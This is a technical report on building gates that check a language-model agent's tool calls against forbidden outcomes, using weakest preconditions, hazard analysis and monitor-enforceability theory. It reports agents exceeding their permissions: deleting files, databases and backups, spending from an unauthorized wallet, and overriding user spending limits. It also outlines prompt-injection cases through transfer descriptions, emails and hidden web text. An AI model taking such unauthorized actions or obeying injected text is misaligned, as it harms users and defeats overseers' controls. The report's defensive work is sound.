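# Deriving permissible tool calls for language model agents by reasoning backward from forbidden outcomes

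## Reasoning backward from a forbidden state to a tool call

A language model agent is a language model together with the software that carries out the operations specified in the model's output. The model only produces text, and some of that text consists of tool calls. A tool call is a request, with arguments, for an operation outside the model, such as sending an email, running a command or paying an invoice. Most tool calls are harmless, but a few delete data, move money or send a password to a stranger.

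To keep an agent from such outcomes, a developer can work backward from them. The developer first describes a forbidden state, a condition of the world or of the record of past actions that must never occur. The developer then calculates when a given tool call is certain not to lead to that state, and installs a program that refuses the call at all other times. The mathematics comes from program verification, the field of proving that programs do what they should, and most of it dates from 1969 and 1975.

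### The agent loop and the gate

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software combines the user's request and standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

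Since the model only proposes tool calls and other software executes them, a separate program can check each call before it runs. This program, called a gate, allows or refuses the call. A gate can be very simple. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of how well agents refuse harmful tasks, uses short functions that take a tool's name and arguments and return true or false. One of them fires when a call would send something to an outside recipient whom nobody has approved. The study used these functions to score agents, but the same code would be a gate if it ran before each call was executed. The functions also fired on 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model, so a gate built from them would produce some false blocks (harmless calls refused) in addition to any misses (harmful calls allowed).

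A task can continue after a refusal. In its experiments, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) handles forbidden proposals in several ways: offering the agent only permitted actions, handing control to a human immediately, or blocking the call and asking the model again, with a human taking over at the fourth consecutive refusal. In each case, a blocked call leaves the environment unchanged.

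Gates also differ in what they check. A policy engine checks calls against written rules. A capability system gives the agent unforgeable references only to the resources it may use. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Some recent designs require a proof that a call is safe. For all of them, someone must first work out which calls to allow.

### Data deleted, funds moved, credentials leaked

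Deletion is the best documented of the three outcomes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that on November 4, 2026, Anthropic's Claude erased a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber pages. Baude got the files back only because Dropbox kept old versions where the agent could not touch them. Cross also describes a September incident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds after being told to change only a test copy. According to Cross, Claude misread where the test copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats this deletion as alleged.

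*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26 an internal OpenAI model assigned to work on a crypto trading app failed to get free test tokens, then spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value.

A hypothetical case in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) illustrates how a gate can prevent leaked credentials. A travel agency's agent is arranging a trip and a visa for a family, and is allowed to send the family's passport only to the consulate. An email arrives, apparently from the visa office, asking for the passport at a different address. The agent tries to comply, but the gate refuses because the address is not on the approved list.

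That email is a prompt injection, which is text meant to redirect an agent that reads it. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. In a test, Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, sent a customer of the bank Bunq two cents with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found attackers using the technique on websites, with hidden text meant to make agents send crypto payments.

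Nobody attacked the agent that deleted Baude's notes, but the email about the passport was an attack. A gate can't reliably tell a mistake from a hijacking, and in the passport example it checks the recipient instead.

### From Hoare's triples to the weakest precondition

Long before agents, programmers had the problem of saying what must be true before an operation so that something else is true after it. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced a notation for this, P {Q} R. It means that if the condition P is true before the program Q starts, then R is true when Q completes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Later authors moved the braces and write {P} Q {R}, as in

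{x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}

where ":=" gives x a new value.

Hoare's rule for such assignments works backward from the postcondition. Whatever must be true of x after the assignment x := f must be true of the expression f before it, so the precondition is the postcondition with every x replaced by f. Here x ≤ 10 becomes x + 1 ≤ 10, which simplifies to x ≤ 9. Hoare's rule of composition joins the triples for two consecutive operations into one when the first operation's postcondition is the second's precondition.

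A true triple may still have a needlessly strict precondition. {x ≤ 3} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10} is also correct, and as a rule for when to run the operation it would turn away a good many harmless cases. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, therefore asked for the weakest precondition, written wp(S, R): the condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the operation S to finish in a state satisfying R. The rules for assignment and sequence are

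wp(x := e, R) = R with e in place of x

wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R))

The sequence rule starts at the end and works back through the last operation, and the resulting condition becomes the goal for the operation before it. The field still uses these rules, and *INVWEAVER* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies them in the same form to verify programs with several loops.

Dijkstra's paper also describes guarded commands, which closely resemble gates. A guarded command is a piece of program that may run only when a condition, its guard, is true. Dijkstra finds the guard by picking an operation that looks useful and computing its weakest precondition for the desired result. The same method applies almost unchanged when the operation is a tool call the model has proposed. A derived precondition is a condition obtained in this way from a forbidden state.

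The guarantee in Dijkstra's weakest precondition that an operation finishes does not carry over to tool calls, because no gate can ensure that a bank's server will answer. Hoare's triples don't require the operation to finish, but they guarantee nothing about a program that never completes, and a payment that hangs forever may still have gone through. Ciliberto and colleagues address this by counting every state a call passes through as one of its results, including states in the middle of a call that never returns. The resulting condition covers the call while it runs but does not guarantee that it will end.

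### A daily limit on transfers

Suppose an agent may make bank transfers, and a day's transfers must not exceed 500 euros. Let s be the total so far. The forbidden state is s > 500, so the condition to preserve is s ≤ 500. A transfer of v euros has the effect s := s + v. The assignment rule gives

wp(s := s + v, s ≤ 500) = (s + v ≤ 500).

If the agent has already spent 420, a transfer is safe exactly when v ≤ 80. A fixed cap of 40 per transfer would also be safe at this point, but it would refuse a harmless payment of 60. A cap of 100 would allow an unsafe payment of 90.

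For a transfer of v followed by one of w, the sequence rule starts with the later payment, which requires s + w ≤ 500 just before it. Working back through the earlier payment replaces s with s + v, giving s + v + w ≤ 500, so the two payments can total at most 80. The gate can enforce this limit one payment at a time, before w is known. If it allows 50 now and records the new total of 470, the same one-step rule will later limit w to 30.

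This already requires a gate to have more information than the functions in *Behavior Beyond Text*, which receive only a tool's name and arguments. Neither includes the running total of 420, so someone has to track it, and the gate's answer depends on that total being correct.

Now let the bank add a fee of up to 5 euros, which the agent learns only afterwards. The effect becomes s := s + v + f, where f may be anything from 0 to 5. A transfer of 78 might bring the total to 498 or to 503. The bank decides which, so the gate has to require that every possible fee leave the total within the limit:

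for every f from 0 to 5, s + v + f ≤ 500.

The worst case determines the limit, so v may be at most 75. Dijkstra applied the same reasoning to choices that the programmer does not control, requiring every branch that might run to lead to an acceptable end.

Suppose the gate checked only whether some fee kept the total within the limit. A fee of zero would satisfy that check, so the bound would return to 80 and the transfer of 78 would pass. This mistake is easy to make because checking whether a call can succeed is sensible in another context. *ToolGate* (2026), a framework that attaches preconditions and postconditions to an agent's tools, defines the weakest precondition with "there exists" a result and uses it to filter out tools that cannot run in the current state. That definition is adequate for filtering. It is also harmless when a tool has only one possible result from each state,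 since "some result" and "every result" are then equivalent. But when results vary, keeping an agent out of a forbidden state requires a definition that covers every possible result.

If a tool's description lists no results for some input, a call with that input trivially passes the test that every result be acceptable. Dijkstra excluded such cases by a law against miracles. Ciliberto and colleagues exclude them for tool calls by requiring the description to list at least one result, so the gate refuses a call the description does not cover.

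Checking one call at a time also lets the gate allow larger transfers, because it can use the first transfer's actual fee when it checks the second. If it had to approve two transfers together in advance, it would have to reserve 10 euros for fees and limit the pair to 70. If it approves a transfer of 40 and then records the fee of 2, bringing the total to 462, it can allow another 33, so the pair comes to 73.

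The same method works for the other two outcomes, with sets instead of sums. Let the forbidden state be one in which a file outside the test copy has disappeared. A command to delete a folder is then safe if every file it would reach, including through junctions, lies inside the test copy. A junction inside the test copy can lead to a folder outside it, so a gate that only compared the folder's name with the name of the test copy would have allowed the deletion. For leaks, Ciliberto and colleagues keep a record of which documents have gone to which recipients and require every pair in it to be on an approved list. A call that sends document d to recipient r may add the pair (d, r) to the record even if delivery fails halfway, because part of the document may already have arrived. Working backward therefore gives the condition that (d, r) must be on the list.

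### Five premises

With the calculation in hand, the case for the whole approach is an argument with five premises.

1. A developer can write the forbidden outcome as a condition on states or on finite histories of actions.
2. The effect model, which describes everything a tool call may change or reveal, includes everything the call may in fact cause.
3. Working back from the outcome gives a condition that a program can compute and that leaves the agent able to finish its task.
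4. The gate can evaluate this condition at the time of the call, from facts the agent cannot forge.
5. Every consequential action passes the gate.

If all five hold, the agent does not reach the forbidden outcome, whatever the model proposes. The argument is by induction over the steps of the agent loop. The agent starts in a state that is not forbidden. Its next action must pass the gate, which allows it only if the derived precondition is true. Every result in the effect model is then acceptable, and the actual result is one of them, so the agent is still in a state that is not forbidden and the same reasoning applies to the next call. The argument does not depend on the model's training, its intentions or what it has read. The effect model must include what happens between calls, because a standing order paid overnight can break the limit without any call from the agent. Handling such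 events may take several rounds of working backward.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for their own system, covering any sequence of requests, including malicious ones. Their seven assumptions are fairly similar to the premises here, and none of them is about the agent's behavior. The clearest difference is in computability, since with each call their agent must supply a proof that the condition holds, and the gate only has to check that proof.

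The logic is sound, so all the difficulty is in the premises. A limit of 500 euros is easier to write as a condition than "Do not embarrass the family." The effect model can also be incomplete. In the transfer example, it fails if the bank charges a fee nobody listed, and the deletion through the junction, as Cross describes it, is the same kind of failure on a disk. The clause about finishing the task is needed because a gate that refuses every call is perfectly safe and its condition is trivial to compute.

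A condition that is true when the gate checks it may be false by the time the call runs. Suppose the gate reads a total of 420, and another program pays out 30 before the agent's transfer of 75 goes through. The gate's reading was correct when it allowed the transfer, but the account still ends the day over the limit. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies this interval between reading and acting, and separates changes that make the safety condition false from changes that leave it true. A gate that refused whenever anything had changed would catch every harmful change, but it would also block safe calls. The running total can also be forged if it comes from the agent's own summary of the day, because an injected instruction can change it to any number.

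Bolin acknowledges that some actions in Codex can bypass the gate, because the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine. Users can connect other tools through MCP, a common standard for plugging outside services into agents, and those tools have to enforce their own restrictions. A condition derived for the shell therefore doesn't prevent a deletion made through one of them.

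### Training and instruction

The usual alternative is to train the model to behave and tell it in the prompt what it must not do. Both help. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. But Ciliberto and colleagues write that training makes compliance more likely without guaranteeing it, and the same is true of instructions. The agent in the September deletion had been told to change only a test copy. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models overrode spending limits that users had set.

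Small chances add up over many calls. If an agent made one harmful call in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one in a thousand calls would be about 63 percent. An attacker who can keep trying does better than chance. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1 percent by the 200th attempt.

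If the premises hold, the gate that enforces the transfer limit will refuse a payment of 90 every time a persuaded model proposes it, even on the 200th attempt. The same gate will allow a payment of 60 to a fraudster, because 60 is less than 75 and the forbidden state covers only the total. Stopping that payment requires either a model that recognizes the fraud or a second forbidden state about who receives the money.

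## Stating what must never happen

The transfer limit took one line to write because it was already a number. Most harms are first described to a developer in words such as "unsafe" or "private", and many are never defined more precisely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents are safe or secure. It found that 61 percent state no requirement and another 24 percent state only general goals. One benchmark tells the agent to refuse "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". The remaining 15 percent, all of which test agents with a narrow job, contain rules that someone can check against a record of the agent's actions, such as an airline's rule that the agent cannot help once a passenger has flown any part of the trip. Missing requirements were more common than vague ones, so the review mainly shows that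 few people have tried to write them down.

### From losses to constraints

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to turn a vague harm into a precise condition. The method, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in a handbook, starts from the premise that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position.

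The analysis begins with losses, which are harms to something stakeholders value, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or a leak of sensitive information. The stakeholders decide which losses count. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. For example, the operator of a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it toward a city, so the release is the hazard. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

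Next the analyst maps which controllers send which commands and what feedback they get. A command is an unsafe control action if, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, it will lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake must act during landing, but braking during a normal takeoff could send the aircraft off the runway. The analyst inverts the unsafe action to get a constraint on the controller, in this case that it must not brake during a normal takeoff. Finally, the analyst works backward from each unsafe action to its possible causes, such as a wheel-speed signal that briefly drops to zero while the aircraft is still moving.

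For an agent, the controller is the language model with its software, the command is a tool call, and the forbidden state is a hazard. In the passport example, the hazard is that the passport reaches an unapproved address, and the loss is whatever a criminal then does with it. The gate can prevent only the hazard. In STPA, an analyst judges which contexts are dangerous, whereas the weakest precondition is calculated, but both methods lead to a condition on when a command may run.

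Leveson and Thomas warn against using words like "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental" in a hazard, because they make the definition circular. A constraint that avoids such words may still be impossible for a gate to check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI, and one of its constraints requires safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times, but no gate could tell from a tool call whether they do.

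### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its example is an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list calendar events, update an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting with a colleague. The agent proposes moving the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment's title. Nobody attacked the agent, and all three tools worked properly.

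Doshi and colleagues first list the stakeholders, who are the user and, indirectly, the other people attending events. They write down what each group values and invert it into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Attendees value timely communication, so a late notice is a loss. They then look for behavior that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email, and decide which losses are important enough to address. This leads to two requirements:

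- REQ1: Notification emails include only essential event details (time, location, title, description), and no private information unless the user explicitly authorizes it.
- REQ2: Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees.

A program cannot check either one, because "private" and "promptly" have no definition. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine them into two specifications:

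- SPEC1: An event's details are private to everyone who is not attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private. Users may explicitly confirm privacy labels. Every email must exclude data private to its recipient.
- SPEC2: One email to every attendee must directly follow each update.

SPEC1 relies on who is attending the appointment, which the calendar already records, instead of a judgment about what is sensitive. Bob is not attending, so the agent may not send him the appointment's title, whether it is a clinic visit or a haircut. This rule also causes false blocks. The fact that the user is busy at noon comes from the appointment too, so on a strict reading the agent could not tell Bob about "another engagement" until the user relaxed the label. SPEC2 turns "promptly" into an order of calls. A gate that can only refuse calls cannot make the agent send an email, and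 *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines which rules such a gate can enforce.

Doshi and colleagues sort their rules into four tiers. Each rule covers either a movement of data or a sequence of calls.

| Tier | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Always denied | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | Required | An email to each attendee after an update |
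| Allowlist | Permitted without asking the user | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Permitted only if the user confirms | Including private information in an email |

Rules in different tiers can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But an agent that listed the events to find the scheduling conflict could then not send the emails on the mustlist. It could obey both rules only by not rescheduling the meeting.

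The test used a model of the tools, messages and labels written in Alloy, a modeling language based on first-order logic. Alloy's analyzer searches all sequences of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data left in an external email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and harmless sequences were still possible, such as rescheduling an event and emailing the participants. The study tests feasibility in a model rather than a deployed system. The model assumes that the labels are correct, and the analyzer would miss a leak that needs more steps than the chosen length. The program that would intercept real tool calls is left to future work.

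### Deleted, moved, leaked

The three outcomes that most need a gate are less clear than they sound. For example, Baude's lecture notes disappeared from their folder, but Dropbox still had old versions. Whether the agent "deleted" the notes depends on whether a file counts as deleted when a backup survives.

Backups are often worse than their owners believe. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) recounts how GitLab lost its production database in 2017 and found several of its backup systems unusable. A snapshot that happened to be six hours old saved the company. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent confused a production database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in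 April 2026, and *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent also deleted the backups.

Under STPA, an analyst may not drop an unsafe action from the list just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail in the worst case. The safeguard needs its own constraint specifying what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For deletion, the first constraint is that protected files stay where they are. The second is that a recent copy exists, that someone has successfully restored from it, and that none of the agent's tools can reach it. Baude's case violated only the first. In the April case, the agent could delete the backups, so they would not have met the second constraint, and a gate enforcing it would have blocked the agent from wiping the database.

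Payments raise a similar problem because a bank can sometimes reverse them. But the gate has to allow or block a payment before the money leaves, when nobody knows whether a reversal will succeed, and the reversal may depend on the recipient's bank. The forbidden state therefore has to be defined by the payment order itself. But if the user asked for the payment, the agent should send that same order.

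Leaks are difficult because nobody can see who has read a secret. In October 2026 an intruder, not an agent, broke into the hosting company Railway. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the intruder obtained and decrypted some customers' stored variables, in at most 1.85 percent of workspaces. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) advised customers who had kept database passwords there to assume that someone else may have them, and warned that creating a new password does not disable the old one. "Leaked" therefore has to mean that a secret may have reached someone it shouldn't, whether or not anyone used it. A leaked password can be made harmless by disabling it, but there is no similar remedy when the details of a medical appointment leak.

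An encrypted secret is hard to classify because it stays safe only as long as its key does. SPEC1's rule about derived information suggests treating it like the unencrypted secret, though this would block some harmless calls.

### Who approved what

Leveson and Thomas point out that if a command were always unsafe, engineers would never include it in the design. Similarly, a developer who wanted no payments at all would not give the agent a payment tool. The remaining calls are harmful only in some contexts, and for deletions, payments and disclosures, that usually depends on whether the right person agreed. The wallet payment in June was an ordinary transfer except that the agent had no permission to make it. REQ1 also bars private information "unless explicitly authorized by the user".

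An account balance or a folder's contents doesn't show whether someone approved an operation, so the state the gate checks must include a record of approvals, with the person who gave each one and the exact operation it covers. In the calendar example, the user's "Yes, sure" answered a question about moving a meeting, so it covered the update to Bob's event but not the disclosure of the appointment. A gate that recorded only "the user approved" would have let the email through.

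An approval also has to have limits. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company rule that refunds above $50 require approval. If the rule applies to each refund separately, an agent can pay out $60 in two halves without asking anyone. And if one approval of a 60-euro payment never expires, the agent can make that payment ten times. With approvals in the record, exact definitions of the three outcomes look like this:

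| Outcome | Forbidden state | What the gate needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data deleted | A protected item is gone from its place or overwritten, and no approval covers that change | The protected items and the approvals |
| Funds moved | The agent has sent a payment order that matches no unused approval in payer, recipient and amount | The approvals and the payments already made under them |
| Credentials leaked | A secret, or something derived from it, may have reached a recipient whom its owner has not approved | The approved recipients of each secret and everything sent so far |

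These definitions leave out some harm. If a fraudster deceives a user into approving a payment, the payment counts as authorized under the second row. The definitions also depend on someone having decided who may approve what. The user can agree to disclose their own appointment, but presumably not Bob's.

### Whether the list of losses is complete

The main objection to starting from forbidden outcomes is that nobody can show the list is complete. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that no one can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm, because new kinds of failure are discovered only through incidents. Even the small calendar example has gaps. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might reschedule a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but their two requirements, which they offer only as an illustration,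 would not prevent either action.

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this covers only the ways a given command can go wrong. People still have to supply the commands and the losses. The four types also help check the list of hazards. If an analyst finds a harmful command that leads to none of them, a hazard is probably missing. Going through the four types for the calendar's update tool would probably turn up the rescheduled high-priority meeting, which fits neither of the two losses, so the analyst would add a third.

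Several groups have tried using language models to draft these analyses. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on car-industry hazard cases drawn from a set of 3,000, all involving a car accelerating or applying torque when it shouldn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score for identifying the people at risk was 1.000, but the best score for identifying the chain of events leading to the hazard was 0.200. The models often left out important details of the scenario. They were also poor at rating how serious a risk was, which a developer must judge when deciding which losses to address. When the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first, they wrongly put 41.0 percent of safety-relevant cases in the class that needs no special safety measures, up from 14.9 percent. On this evidence, a model can help list stakeholders, but an expert should check its account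 of how they could be harmed.

A program can check part of a draft. In Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues' *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague words ("timely") and claims that the analysis is "complete". But the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely, so every slot can be filled even though a loss is missing. The average number of unsafe actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a fourfold difference on the same systems makes it doubtful that either list is complete.

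The order of work may matter as well. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI draft tend to check what is there instead of looking for what is missing. In a numerical illustration, an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the problems and the AI alone finds 65 percent. Siddique assumes that reading the draft first reduces the engineer's chance of finding a problem the AI missed to 16.8 percent of its normal value, and that a shortened schedule reduces it further, to 60 percent of that. Together they find

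0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68,

which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer works first and then asks the AI for gaps, the figure is about 0.90. These inputs are assumptions, not measurements, and the ranking depends on them. If reading the draft had no effect on the engineer and the schedule stayed the same, starting from it would find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.95 and come out ahead. Writing one's own list first is still a cheap precaution.

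Leaving a loss off the list does not weaken protection against the others, since each forbidden state has its own derived precondition. Developers can also make omissions less likely by giving an agent fewer tools and a narrower job. Doshi and colleagues concentrate on task-specific agents because precise requirements are hard to articulate for an agent with a wide scope. Developers can also refuse every call that no rule explicitly permits. This blocks kinds of calls that nobody foresaw, but permitted calls can still cause unforeseen harm. The email to Bob, for example, was a permitted kind of call, sent to a legitimate recipient about a meeting the user had agreed to move.

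## Which outcomes a check before each call can prevent

Whether a gate can enforce a rule depends largely on the rule's logical form. For example, the calendar agent's rule that an email must follow each update is precise, but a gate cannot enforce it.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. A property is the set of runs that obey some rule. For an agent, a run can also be the sequence of its tool calls.

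A safety property forbids something bad. Any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. In symbols, P is a safety property if

for every run σ outside P there is a number i such that, for every continuation τ, the first i steps of σ followed by τ are also outside P.

The daily transfer limit of 500 euros is a safety property because once the day's transfers total 503 euros, nothing the agent does next can undo the violation.

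A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually:

for every finite record α there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

"Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property. An unanswered request may still be answered later, no matter how much time has passed, so no finite record can prove that the property has been violated.

Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. For example, a Hoare triple states a safety property, and Dijkstra's weakest precondition adds a liveness property, the guarantee that the program finishes.

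The definitions of deleted data, moved funds and leaked credentials given earlier are all safety properties. The one for moved funds is a safety property because it requires approval before the agent pays, so an unapproved payment violates it immediately. If later approval were enough, no finite record could show a violation, because someone might still approve the payment. Similarly, "every lost file is eventually restored" is a liveness property, while "the agent deletes nothing unless a tested copy exists" is a safety property.

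### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and ending the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares several runs. It also cannot allow an unacceptable sequence of steps on the assumption that later steps will repair it, because it cannot predict those steps and the program might stop at any moment. Finally, it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any rule enforceable under these conditions is a safety property.

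One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it blocks all messages. A gate that applied the same rule to an agent would stop the agent from reading a password file and emailing the contents, but after any file read it would also block every harmless email for the rest of the session.

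Access control is a safety property too, because a forbidden operation breaks the rule as soon as it happens. The rule "nobody is denied a resource forever" is not a safety property, but it becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. Information flow isn't a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the program would have done with a different secret. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one, but it will also stop some acceptable runs. This report defines leaks with such a rule, which forbids any call through which a secret *may* reach an unapproved recipient.

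Schneider also found that when several monitors run together, the program obeys all their rules, so a developer can write and test each rule separately.

### Holding calls back and adding new ones

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as well as stop the program. The paper requires every monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions that occur always obey the rule being enforced, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

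An edit automaton can suppress and insert actions. Ligatti and colleagues proved that it can enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check. The automaton holds back every action until the whole sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. In their example, a customer who takes some apples must also pay for them, in either order. If the customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment until the customer takes the apples. If the sale is never completed, neither action takes effect.

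This works only if the monitor can delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that must pass on each acceptable action before they receive the next one. Under this restriction, even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if the program can produce any sequence of actions. To prevent an incomplete sale, the automaton has to suppress the payment, but if the customer was about to take the apples, it has interfered with an acceptable run.

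They write that this stricter standard usually suits interactive programs, which need an action's result before they continue. Agents are interactive in this sense because each call's output goes into the next prompt. If a gate held a payment until the agent confirmed it, but the agent waited for the bank's receipt before confirming, the agent would never confirm and the payment would never be sent. The software could report the payment as pending, but the agent would then have to confirm it without a receipt.

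### The theorem for irreversible tool calls

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray adapts these results to gates that must decide on each tool call before it runs and cannot undo it afterwards. Ray's gate is sound if the executed calls never break the rule beyond repair, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it allows every call of a compliant run, unchanged and at the moment the agent proposes it. The theorem is that a gate with both qualities exists exactly when two conditions hold:

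- The rule is a safety property that at least one run satisfies.
- The gate can recognize the acceptable histories, which are the finite records that some continuation would turn into a compliant run.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate. If a program can recognize acceptable histories, the gate runs it on the calls executed so far plus the proposed call, and refuses the call if that history is unacceptable. The executed calls always form an acceptable history, so the gate is sound. Every beginning of a compliant run is an acceptable history, so the gate refuses no calls in such a run and is transparent.

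Conversely, if a gate is sound and transparent, both conditions must hold. Suppose the rule were not a safety property. Then some endless run would break the rule even though each of its finite beginnings could still be completed acceptably. Let the agent propose the calls of this run in order. At the tenth call, the gate has the same information as in some compliant run that begins with the same ten calls. Because the gate is transparent, it must allow the call in the compliant run, so it also allows it here. The same is true of every other call, so the gate allows the whole forbidden run, which contradicts its soundness.

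Ray shows that the gate can recognize acceptable histories by running it on any finite sequence of calls and checking whether it refuses one. A sound and transparent gate allows the entire sequence exactly when the sequence is an acceptable history.

Ray's example of a rule that a gate can't enforce is "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the gate allows a proposed payment, the money is gone and the agent may never confirm. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have stopped a run in which the agent would have paid and then confirmed. Nothing in the record at that point distinguishes the two cases. Randomizing some of the gate's decisions doesn't help, and neither does letting it replace the payment with another call, because a compliant run requires the original payment. The developer can instead change the rule to require confirmation before payment. A gate can enforce that version,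 although it rules out any confirmation that depends on a receipt.

The theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. In practice, those answers may come from a judge that can be wrong.

The condition about recognizing histories also excludes some safety properties. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a monitor that makes no mistakes exists exactly when a program can decide, for every finite record, whether it is forbidden. If no program can, any monitor that stops every forbidden record also stops infinitely many permitted ones. For example, the rule "never save a script that would delete protected files if someone ran it" is a safety property because saving such a script breaks it immediately, but no program can work out what every possible script would do. Instead of checking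 scripts when the agent saves them, the developer can check each deletion when a script runs. Amer and colleagues likewise favor controlling an agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them. Their theorem gives no error rate, so an imperfect check on scripts could still be accurate on the ones agents usually write.

### The email after the calendar change

The calendar rule requires an email to every other attendee directly after each update. Like any property, it splits into a safety part (no other call comes between an update and its emails) and a liveness part (the emails get sent).

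A gate can enforce the safety part by keeping a set D, initially empty, of people who still need to be told about the latest update.

- While D is empty, the gate allows an update and then sets D to the event's other attendees.
- While D is not empty, the gate allows only an email about that update to someone in D, and then removes that person from D.

After the agent moves a meeting with Bob, the gate blocks every other call until the agent has emailed him. That may well be enough in practice, but the agent can also stop without sending the email, and Bob then turns up at the old time. By Ray's definition the gate is sound even then, because an email could still complete the record.

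The gate can also leave the agent stuck. If the mail server is down, the agent cannot send the email, and it cannot move the meeting back either, because moving it is another update. The developer could allow this one reversal, but the rule would then become "notify the attendees or undo the change".

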